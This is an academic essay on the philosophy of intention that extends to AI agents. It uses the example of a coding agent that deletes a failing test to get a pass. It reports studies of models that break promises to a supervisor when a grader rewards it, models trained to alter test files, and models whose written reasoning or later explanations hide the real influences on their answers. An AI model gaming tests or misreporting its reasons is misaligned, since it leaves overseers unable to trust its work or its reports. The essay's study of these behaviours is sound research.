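Some philosophers, including Gideon Yaffe and Sarah Paul, also deny that the line between intending and doing is arbitrary. A woman who has decided to make an omelette on Sunday can stop wondering what to cook, and may turn down an invitation to lunch, before she has touched an egg. We could call turning down the invitation an early phase of making the omelette, but that would use the word "making" much more broadly than usual.

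### Describing how we ask and answer "Why?"

Wiseman argues in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* that Anscombe wanted to describe accurately how people use the concept of intention, and that she had a moral reason for doing so. Anscombe may therefore not have been offering a theory of action.

In 1956, Oxford University decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe objected that he was guilty of mass murder. One of Truman's defenders said that a man isn't responsible just because "his signature is at the foot of the order". The following year, the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith asked in the BBC's magazine *The Listener* whether Truman's act was signing an order, killing Japanese people or saving lives. Anscombe, who was then giving the lectures that became *Intention*, admitted that it can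 be extremely difficult to say what the character of an act is.

On Wiseman's reading, Anscombe's book answers this kind of question by setting out distinctions that people already know how to draw. "I am going to fail this exam" may express an intention or make a prediction. A woman may jump intentionally or involuntarily. She may leave the room with the intention of fetching someone, or the thought of having to fetch him may upset her so much that it drives her out. Anscombe tries to say when each description is true. She concentrates on intentional action because the order that "Why?" reveals is easiest to see there. Wiseman calls this priority "a matter of method and not metaphysics", so on this reading Anscombe isn't an early primitivist.

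Roger Teichmann likewise thinks that the exchange of question and answer is part of what Anscombe is investigating. Other readers treat it as a way to pick out intentional actions, which can be dropped once we know what those actions have in common. Teichmann thinks we come to understand intention by asking what purposes people have in asking each other "Why?" McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention* gives a similar reading, but notes that Anscombe also asks whether "intention" has a single sense across its uses. McGinn thinks this question isn't typical of Wittgenstein, and that it leads Anscombe to conclusions about the essential nature of the concept that have no parallel in his work.

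The cat belongs in such a description because people also ask and answer this question about cats. The cat takes no part in the conversation, but neither does a man when two strangers across the street discuss what he is doing.

An early reviewer, Illtyd Trethowan, wondered whether the results of so much hard work were banal. Wiseman answers that they are common knowledge but have important uses. In one of Anscombe's examples, someone posts a box of chocolates, poisons her aunt and secures a legacy, all in one act. If murder is always wrong, we need to be able to say that she was poisoning her aunt, and that "I was only posting some chocolates" is no defence.

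A more serious difficulty is that a whole community may be mistaken when it talks about intentions. People have believed that storms strike on purpose, and an accurate description of how they talked wouldn't show that they were wrong. Wiseman and Teichmann could reply that asking "Why?" includes ways of correcting the answers. Someone who hears about Hershberger's chicks, for instance, may reconsider why they were running without needing a new concept. I think this reply is sound but incomplete. It shows that people can correct their judgements about animals, but they do so using facts that come from experiments, not from the way people talk.

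### Explaining a concept by its connections

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a general defence of explanations that don't reduce one idea to others. In *Analysis and Metaphysics* (1992), he contrasted breaking a concept down into simpler ones with tracing its connections to other concepts, which need not be simpler. He thought we can't fully explain either knowledge or perception without mentioning the other. Such an explanation eventually becomes circular, but we can still learn from it if the circle includes enough concepts.

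For intentional action, the circle would include wanting, trying, perceiving, knowing what one is doing, having reasons, deciding and deserving blame. We can use these connections to judge whether the woman who blinked at an insect was trying to blink. She would have blinked even if she had badly wanted to keep her eye open, say for an eye test, and she couldn't have put the blink off. Someone who winks on purpose could have kept the eye open or winked later. This difference is grounds for saying that she wasn't trying to blink, though it doesn't define trying.

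The connections also help to explain why the cat seems both like us and unlike us. It wants the bird, looks for it, tries to catch it and can fail, but it doesn't promise to catch the bird, explain itself or apologise. Only some of the connections hold for the cat, and a philosopher who denies that cats act intentionally may be thinking of the ones that don't.

Levy objects to any view on which acting intentionally and intending each depend on the other. Children would then have to grasp both at once, and he thinks the experiments show that they don't. But a follower of Strawson is describing the concept that adults have, and what a child learns first may later become part of something more complicated, as Butterfill pointed out about a similar argument that children understand knowledge before belief. Levy's evidence of continuity makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since adults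 can go on seeing chases in moving shapes after learning much more about what a chase is.

A connective account may still include too many connections. Almost everything connects with almost everything else, so we need to know which connections matter most. Strawson's approach lets us say that losing one connection matters less than losing another, but it gives us no way to measure how much each matters.

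### What the concept is for

Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, asks what people use the concept of intentional action to do, rather than what conditions an action must meet to be intentional. Someone sitting outside a coffee shop may see a couple walking, a door slamming, a dog barking and a person tripping, all within seconds. People can criticise, praise or otherwise assess almost anything anyone does, but they can't pay attention to all of it.

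We could try to work out directly which of the things people do most deserve assessment, but we often lack the information. An onlooker who sees one person greet another may learn only weeks later that the greeting caused offence. Kelley thinks that we use a shortcut and attend first to what people do intentionally. We can usually tell at a glance what they are doing intentionally. It is also roughly the right thing to attend to, since people can change what they consciously control, and what they do on purpose tells us something about them. Other concepts would make worse shortcuts. To tell whether someone acted of their own free will, for example, we might have to find out about coercion, addiction or lack of sleep.

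Kelley uses this idea to explain the Knobe effect. In Joshua Knobe's experiment, the chairman of a company starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment but not caring. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will instead help the environment, and he cares just as little, most people say that he didn't help it intentionally. His control is the same in both versions. According to Kelley, control comes in degrees, and people more readily call a borderline case intentional when they can already see that it calls for assessment. This applies only where there is some control of the relevant kind. Someone who forgets a partner's birthday may well deserve criticism, but he exercised no such control, so we don't say that he forgot it on purpose.

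The same idea would explain why philosophers disagree about Davidson's man with the carbon copies. He is an atypical case because he lacks the knowledge people normally have of what they are doing, but we can still sensibly praise or blame him for the result.

Kelley thinks that we also have conflicting inclinations about animals. Many animals act skilfully, flexibly and consciously, so it is easy to say that they act intentionally. But their behaviour is seldom what we most need to assess, so some people hesitate to say this. Kelley may underestimate how often people assess animals. A dog's owner will scold it for taking a roast from the table, but not for knocking over a glass with its tail. She distinguishes between what the dog does intentionally and what it does by accident, much as she would with a child.

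A critic could object that this theory is about us rather than the cat, since whether a cat stalks on purpose can't depend on our need to save attention. Kelley's partial answer is that the concept tracks a kind of control that the cat has or lacks whatever we think, and our needs affect only how much control is enough, much as we decide at what age a person counts as an adult without affecting how anyone grows. Since Kelley credits many animals with nearly complete control, a stalking cat should be well above any reasonable threshold. But whether an animal with much less control acts intentionally may depend on our interests.

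### Does repeated failure show that there is no definition?

Philosophers have been looking for a definition of intentional action for more than sixty years, and no proposal has won general agreement. This doesn't prove that no definition exists. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves for well over a century before anyone defined continuity precisely. Some philosophers are still looking, and one of the more recent attempts is Persson's reduction, summarized in the *Conclusion* to his 2019 book.

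Kelley notes that proposals in terms of knowledge, intention, reasons, causes, guidance and counterfactuals have all met whole classes of convincing counterexamples, not just one or two bizarre ones. An example from O'Brien suggests why. A person can intentionally drink a beer from habit, addiction, embarrassment or a sense of duty, or because she planned to weeks ago, and it is hard to find a precise psychological condition that all these cases meet. If Kelley is right that we adjust the concept to what we need to assess, we should expect counterexamples to any precise condition.

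A definition needn't be precise. "An adult is a fully grown person" is a good definition, although it is vague about how much growth is enough. Kelley accepts that intentional actions are in some sense under conscious control and in some sense attributable to the agent. A vague definition like this might succeed if someone could explain control and attribution without relying on the idea of doing something on purpose. Causal theorists had trouble doing this when they tried to repair their accounts, which seems to me better evidence against a reductive analysis than how long people have searched for one.

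Even a proof that no definition exists wouldn't establish primitivism. "Breakfast" is hard to define in a way that covers every case, but nobody concludes that breakfast is a basic thing we should use to explain others. A primitivist has to show that intentional action explains something, as Levy tries to do with intending.

### Deciding cases without a definition

Accounts without definitions can still settle cases, and most of them easily settle the case of Davidson's climber. On Thompson's account, the climber's hands don't open as a phase of anything he is doing, so he doesn't let go intentionally. If someone asks him why he let go, he will answer that he didn't, and that he lost his grip. Kelley can say that the climber had no control over his hands at the time. Only the bare claim that intentional action is basic doesn't help settle the case.

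Thompson's account assumes the difference between hands that open *in order to* drop someone and hands that just open. A causal theorist may object that this is cheating, but Thompson is entitled to assume the difference because he never promised to explain it in other terms. As a result, his account can't help someone who knows everything about the climber's nerves and desires and still isn't sure which of the two happened.

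The accounts are less helpful with Levy's passing example of a sleepwalker who makes herself a cup of tea. She fills the kettle in order to boil the water and boils the water in order to make the tea, so her behaviour has the same structure as making an omelette. But she can't say what she is doing, and she will be surprised to hear of it the next morning. She controls her movements well enough to avoid scalding herself, but not consciously. Levy treats her as a possible exception to the rule that goal-directed behaviour by an agent is intentional. Thompson's followers would have to decide whether a sleeping person can have the idea of making tea, which is supposed to unite the phases of the action. Kelley could call her a borderline case and expect people to disagree about her, and they probably would.

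## Can a formal definition identify what an AI agent intends?

An AI agent is an AI system, often built on a language model, that uses tools to pursue tasks over many steps. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its software and asks it to get the tests to pass. Tests are small programs that check whether the software works. The agent deletes the one test that was failing. The company will want to know whether the agent intended to weaken the checks or only to get a passing result.

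Computer scientists have defined intention for AI agents in ways that don't require the agent to give a reason. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed one such definition, which later researchers have taken up, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. It says that an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent.

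In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

This also works for the cat that flattened seedlings while stalking a bird. The cat would still stalk the bird if the seedlings were going to be flattened anyway, but it would stop if it already had the bird.

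### The formal statement

People often act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would be enough to make her give. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an intended outcome to be part of a set of outcomes that together account for the choice. The set must include only outcomes needed to account for it, which excludes the charity's newsletter that Alice also starts to receive.

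Luck needs a refinement too. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into a minefield by itself, the spy wanted this to happen but didn't intentionally cause it. The definition therefore has to specify the circumstances in which the agent intends an outcome. In slightly simplified notation, it runs:

> An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting *e* if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y (with *e* among the settings for every variable in O), and an alternative policy π′ in the reference set, such that
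>
> EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed as under π),
>
> and no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does given what it observes. A setting is one way everything outside the agent's control might turn out. EU(π), the expected utility of π, is how good π's results are for the agent, averaged over the settings and weighted by their probability. The reference set contains the policies the agent could have followed instead. Fixing Y "as under π" means supposing that the agent follows π′ but, in the chosen settings, the variables in Y still take the values π would have given them.

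The definition uses a causal model, which specifies how the agent's decision, chance events and the agent's utility depend on one another. This model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model, so an agent can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect.

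The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to run the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if that step were already done. If someone might switch the robot off before the coffee arrives, it intends to prevent that too.

### The agent that deletes a test

Suppose the coding agent's utility rises by 1 if the tests pass. Fixing the bug lowers its utility by 0.3, and deleting the failing test lowers it by 0.1. Doing nothing doesn't change its utility, but the tests still fail. Deleting the test also reduces test coverage, the share of the software that the tests check, but the agent's utility doesn't depend on coverage.

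| Action | Utility | Utility if a pass is guaranteed | Utility if lost coverage is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Delete the test | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent deletes the test because doing so gives it 0.9, the most it can get. If the tests were going to pass whatever it did, doing nothing would give it 1, which is at least as good as 0.9, so it intends the pass. If coverage were going to fall whatever it did, the alternatives would still give it only 0.7 and 0, so it doesn't intend the loss of coverage on its own account. Guaranteeing both the pass and the loss would make doing nothing worth 1, but guaranteeing the pass alone is enough for that, so it doesn't intend the loss as part of a larger set either.

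This answer depends on what we compare deleting the test with. If fixing the bug is the only alternative in the reference set, guaranteeing a pass changes nothing, because the tests would have passed anyway. The agent then doesn't count as intending the pass. If we add a variable for the effort the work takes and hold it at 0.1 while the agent fixes the bug, fixing the bug is worth 0.9, as much as deleting the test. So the agent deletes the test *rather than do nothing* in order to get a pass, and *rather than fix the bug* in order to save effort. Both seem to be correct answers to "Why?" when people with different expectations ask it.

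### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

The idea of a reference set, the alternatives with which an action is compared, comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They imagine someone who can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, ruined shoes at −10.5 and the bother of a rescue at −1, so he saves George, for a total of 9 instead of 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends just to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, which most people would call the moral choice, he also intends to spare his shoes. They accept that people may disagree about which alternatives belong in the set.

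They also show that which intentions the definition identifies can depend on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death.

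The same thing can happen with the coding agent. It intends to remove the test, because that is how it gets a pass. We can say that it doesn't intend the lost coverage only if its model represents this loss as something different from the removal. An agent whose model didn't separate the two would intend both, though it would behave in exactly the same way.

The two definitions differ over which outcome an agent intends. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible for the variables it intends to affect. This works for a surgeon who operates on a dying patient, since she intends the cure and not the death. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a recommendation algorithm that gains whenever a user keeps watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app on, but its recommendations don't affect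 whether that happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in this case. Ward and colleagues' definition implies that it intends the user to watch only when its recommendation determines whether they do, which is surely right.

A company might still hold its agent's designers responsible for the lost coverage. Lawyers use the term "oblique intent" for side effects that someone foresees as almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when a man bombs a plane for the insurance money. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. An agent that foresaw the loss of coverage as almost certain could intend it obliquely, even if it didn't delete the test in order to reduce coverage.

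### Testing systems whose preferences we don't know

We know the coding agent's utilities because we made them up. For a real system, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition: we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy, instead of comparing utilities. This is more like giving a rat its pellets whether or not it presses the lever than like outcome devaluation, which makes the pellets less attractive. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024), which draws on Anscombe, likewise proposes finding an action's intended effects by controlling for some of its effects. Knowing everything an action causes isn't enough, because it has indefinitely many effects and the agent doesn't intend them all.

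Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree for an agent that meets two conditions. The agent must always find the best policy, however we change its situation, and it must depart from an alternative only when it strictly gains from doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, if at all.

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so nobody watching the training could have told whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. When they later put the coin right in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places,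 stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by their definition it did intend to get the coin.

They also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. In another exchange, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek help.

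In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised this all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was explicitly mentioned.

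But the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and drew attention to the explosive. One could separate these effects by adding a sentence that names C-4 but doesn't say what the user knows. If GPT-4 refused then too, we couldn't infer from its refusal whether it had meant to teach anyone. The aspirin exchange needs a similar check, because recommending aspirin is also safer when an ambulance is on its way.

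The behavioural definition also covers too much. A thermostat meets it, because it turns the heating on but would leave it off if something else were keeping the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, and sensibly say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. But this means that passing the test isn't enough to show intention, and that we also need an independent reason to regard the system as an agent.

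### Scores for intention

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures how strongly an agent's behaviour points towards an outcome. Let P_max be the probability of the outcome if the agent did its best to bring it about, P_min the probability if it did its best to avoid it, and P the probability given what it actually does. The measure, which he calls the intention quotient, is

> (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

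The denominator is the agent's "agency", the difference it could make. If the agency is close to zero, even a high quotient is poor evidence.

Cano Córdoba illustrates this with a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient for hitting the pedestrian is 0.73, but its agency is only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. He therefore varies the scenario, for example by drying the road or removing the truck, and averages the results. The average score is 0.86 for a driver he programmed to hit the pedestrian when it could, 0.53 for one that ignores pedestrians and 0.14 for a cautious one.

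This puts the three drivers in the right order, but the quotient doesn't distinguish an agent's goal from its side effects. When the coding agent deletes the test, it is certain both to pass and to lose coverage. It could have brought about or avoided either result, so it scores 1 for both. Varying the situation would help distinguish them. If fixing the bug became easier than deleting the test, the agent would fix it, and its quotient for losing coverage would fall to 0 while its quotient for passing stayed at 1.

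Cano Córdoba claims only to measure *evidence* of intention, because his method doesn't examine what an agent believes. He gives the example of a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. In a 30 zone it would appear to be speeding on purpose, even though it was trying to drive at the limit.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score for whole systems to help decide how much human oversight each needs. An evaluator rates a system's purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence, each from 0 to 4. The average places the system on one of five levels of "functional intentionality". They estimate that a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3, the second-highest level. They haven't yet tested the scheme on real systems.

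Such a score might be useful to a regulator, but the company can't use it to determine whether its agent meant to reduce coverage, because it doesn't measure intent toward any particular outcome. The averaging is also odd, because a system that scored 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, the same level as the contract drafter, though it is hard to see what a system with no purpose could intend.

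### Changing what a model believes

Both the C-4 exchange and the misread speed limits show that we need to know how the agent sees its situation. One approach is to probe the agent's internal representations, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does alongside tests of behaviour. Another is to change what the agent believes and see how it responds.

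*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Developers train many models by having an automated grader score their work, and a model may come to aim at a good score instead of at what its users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two aims produce the same behaviour. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes in the style it has learned that the grader prefers, the copies are following the grader and not the users.

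The documents had to describe both parties. In early trials that described only one, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its users. To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a known party. The method generally identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

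They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the work only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% after learning the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model's beliefs about the grader made much more difference later in training.

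Two other models in the study resemble the coding agent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on programming tasks, and they had learned to get their work accepted by altering the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short programming problems, recording only which of two ways of building a list each model used. In one model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the training. In the other, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. This suggests that the first model had learned to aim at the grader's approval in general, not just to alter test files.

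This method gives better evidence of what a model is trying to get than a test that only guarantees a pass. A pass normally comes with the grader's approval, and a model that wanted either would stop working if it had both. Teaching the model that it can get one without the other lets us see which it pursues. The method can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, but on Ward and colleagues' definition, it would intend to get approval in both cases.

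The conclusions are about the original model, but the behaviour comes from copies with extra training. Højmark and colleagues have to assume that this training changed the beliefs it was meant to change and little else that matters. They took care to describe only what people and graders prefer in the documents, not how a model behaves, but they didn't broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks.

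### Is it a reductive analysis?

Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, the second of Anscombe's three uses of the word, which they distinguish from the other two. They don't define intentional action. Someone drumming his fingers for no reason acts intentionally, but there may be no further outcome we could guarantee that would make him stop.

Even as an account of the intention with which someone acts, the definition assumes an agent that already has beliefs and preferences. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the definition behavioural rather than mentalistic, but that describes only the second version. The first depends on the agent's own picture of the world and on what is good for the agent. This doesn't make the definition circular if we can explain belief and preference without mentioning intention, but it leaves open which systems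 have beliefs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions are rewarded without learning how their world works. If developers reward such an agent for an outcome, we might say that it wants that outcome, but it is less clear that it believes its action will bring the outcome about.

Davidson's example of Larry raises a more serious problem for the definition. Larry went to the barber for a haircut, and not for the cream soda he also wanted. Suppose the haircut is worth 10 to him, the soda 5, and the trip itself −1, so that going is worth 14. If he were sure of getting the haircut anyway, staying home would be worth only 10, and he would still go. If he were sure of getting both anyway, staying home would be worth 15, and he would stay. The smallest set of outcomes that would make staying home at least as good as going, if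 they were guaranteed, therefore contains both. So by the definition he intends to get both, even though he didn't go for the soda.

The definition gives this result because it derives an agent's intentions from all its preferences. That is reasonable for an ideal agent, which always takes all its preferences into account, but Larry didn't act on his wish for soda. AI agents might also be able to have preferences that play no part in a choice. Finding out would require studying how they work, since assuming that they maximise utility can't settle the question. The behavioural version might do better, since Larry would presumably stay at home if someone cut his hair there. But it would then identify why he went from his behaviour, and lose the formal connection with his preferences.

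The definition also assumes that the agent has made a decision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that to intend an action itself, an agent must have had at least two options and expected at least as much utility from this one as from any other. They conclude that Davidson's climber didn't intend to let go, because by the time his hands opened he had no alternative. That is right, but we must first judge that he had lost control of his hands. Their condition is also too strict, because it excludes people who knowingly do what they expect to be worse for them, such as someone who stays up late on purpose and expects to regret it.

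A software agent could have an accident like the climber's. Suppose its plan to delete the test sets off a fault that garbles its next command, and the garbled command happens to delete the test. If we treat whatever the system outputs as its decision, the calculation is the same as before, and by the formula the agent intended the pass. To call the deletion an accident, we would have to distinguish the commands the agent chooses from those it outputs without choosing, and the formula provides no way to do that.

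## When an AI agent gives a reason, is it the reason it acted on?

Suppose the company asks its coding agent why it deleted the failing test, and the agent replies that the test no longer matched what the software is supposed to do. A cat could never give such an answer. On the reason-giving definition, the answer would show that the agent deleted the test intentionally. But the agent might have given the same answer if it had deleted the test just to get a passing result.

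### Why fluent answers prove little

According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), developers first train a chatbot's network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a collection of text that often runs to trillions of words. They then train it on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its answers.

The training text contains many explanations people give for their actions. To predict it well, a model has to learn which explanations usually follow which actions. It can therefore give a good reason for deleting a test whether it deleted the test for that reason, for another reason or because of a fault. It could explain the deletion just as fluently if another agent had done it.

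People find such explanations hard to discount, because until recently only people could hold a conversation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) warns that seemingly goal-directed text is poor evidence that a model has a goal, because models learn to mimic people. It recommends looking inside the model for a state that matches the goal.

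A model that predicts words could still act for reasons, because what it learned to do in training doesn't fully describe what it does afterwards. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it can't the "redescription fallacy". The training is still a reason to discount a model's explanations until we have tested them.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, suggests a test for self-knowledge, which a model's description of its own state passes only if the description would have been different had the state been different. The study notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. A model might say that it carried the one, because people explain addition that way, whatever its network did.

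### Hints that models don't mention

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

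Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed this answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

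It found that models acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases, ranging from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in 36% of cases and the professor in 54%, but they acknowledged a hint about what the automated grader expected in 78% and an answer from a database that someone had accessed without permission in 79%.

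A rough keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it. But the models weren't asked to explain themselves, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of what led to it.

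The percentages also depend on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 75% of cases in Young's experiment, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. A different method of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%. Young also counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. If a model would sometimes have switched anyway, it was right not to mention the hint in those cases.

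*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests of this kind overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replies instead that we should treat written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, rather than as a report of every step. Similarly, a detective can learn a lot from a shopping list about what someone will buy without learning why she wants it.

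The evidence about newer models is encouraging. Anthropic reports that the reasoning Claude Opus 4.8 writes is a good guide to what it does next. That would help the company foresee that its agent was about to delete a test, but it wouldn't guarantee that the reason the agent gave for deleting it was the one it acted on.

An unmentioned hint also isn't necessarily a concealed reason. The professor's opinion, like the position of the stockings, might influence a choice without being the reason for it. It might make a weak argument look convincing to a model, which might then act on that argument. The hint that describes the grader is different, because a model can use it to get the mark. If the model chooses an answer to get the mark and then writes out a chemical argument for it, the argument isn't its operative reason.

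### Asking the model afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models "Why?" directly. They began with 50 requests that get very stable answers. For example, when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models almost always included Einstein.

The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, and the model continued from it. One version gave a hateful reason for leaving Einstein out, that he was human and the writer hated humans. Another gave a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They ran each request 100 times with each kind of reason.

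| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still included the expected item | Replies that gave the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hateful | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hateful | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hateful | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 14% | 14% |

Without the inserted sentence, every model included the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the sentence changed the lists. Yet the models usually gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

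Some of these figures may make the models look worse than they were. Hao and colleagues counted replies from all 30,000 altered runs, including those in which the model listed the item anyway and so had no omission to explain. This could matter for DeepSeek-R1, but not much for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always left the item out and still hardly ever gave the inserted reason.

Hao and colleagues also found that patterns of internal activity associated with flattery and deception were strong while models were making up explanations. This is consistent with a model hiding an unacceptable reason, but also with one writing the sort of excuse people write, without aiming to deceive the person who asked.

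The inserted sentence seems to have been the model's operative reason, if models have such reasons at all. The model left the item out because of that sentence and would otherwise have included it. The reason came from the researchers, but people also get reasons from others, and the model treated the omission as its own decision when the sentence appeared in its reasoning. When the researchers put a similar instruction in the user's message instead, the model attributed the omission to the user. Asked why they had left the item out, the models mostly gave a reason other than the inserted one.

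### A word the model didn't mean

An agent can also reject the question "Why?" by replying that it didn't mean to do the thing. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply themselves with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When they then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident.

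The researchers had also recorded the pattern of activity that represents bread inside the model. When they added this pattern to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept that it had intended to say "bread". It also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

They repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its reply, had no similar effect. So when the model disowned a word, its answer depended partly on its own earlier activity, not only on whether the word fit the text.

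This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a fluent explanation, because it meets the condition that a different state should produce a different answer. But the earlier activity may have represented only the topic of bread, not an intention to say "bread". Someone who has been thinking about bread might also accept that she had meant to say it. And the researchers had chosen the word, so the model's explanation was false, much like that of the man who praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling.

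The ability is also unreliable. In a related experiment, researchers told Opus 4.1 that they might insert a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. It detected and named the inserted concept only about 20% of the time, though it reported no inserted thoughts in 100 trials without one. Models trained only to predict text showed no overall success, which suggests that training on a great deal of writing about human introspection isn't enough to produce the ability.

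### Planning a rhyme

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for intentions inside language models without relying on the models' self-reports. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he describes five features that intentions typically have. An intention directs behaviour instead of describing the world. It can concern the distant future and leave details open. It commits the agent to one option and guides further planning, as when someone who intends to go on holiday looks for tickets.

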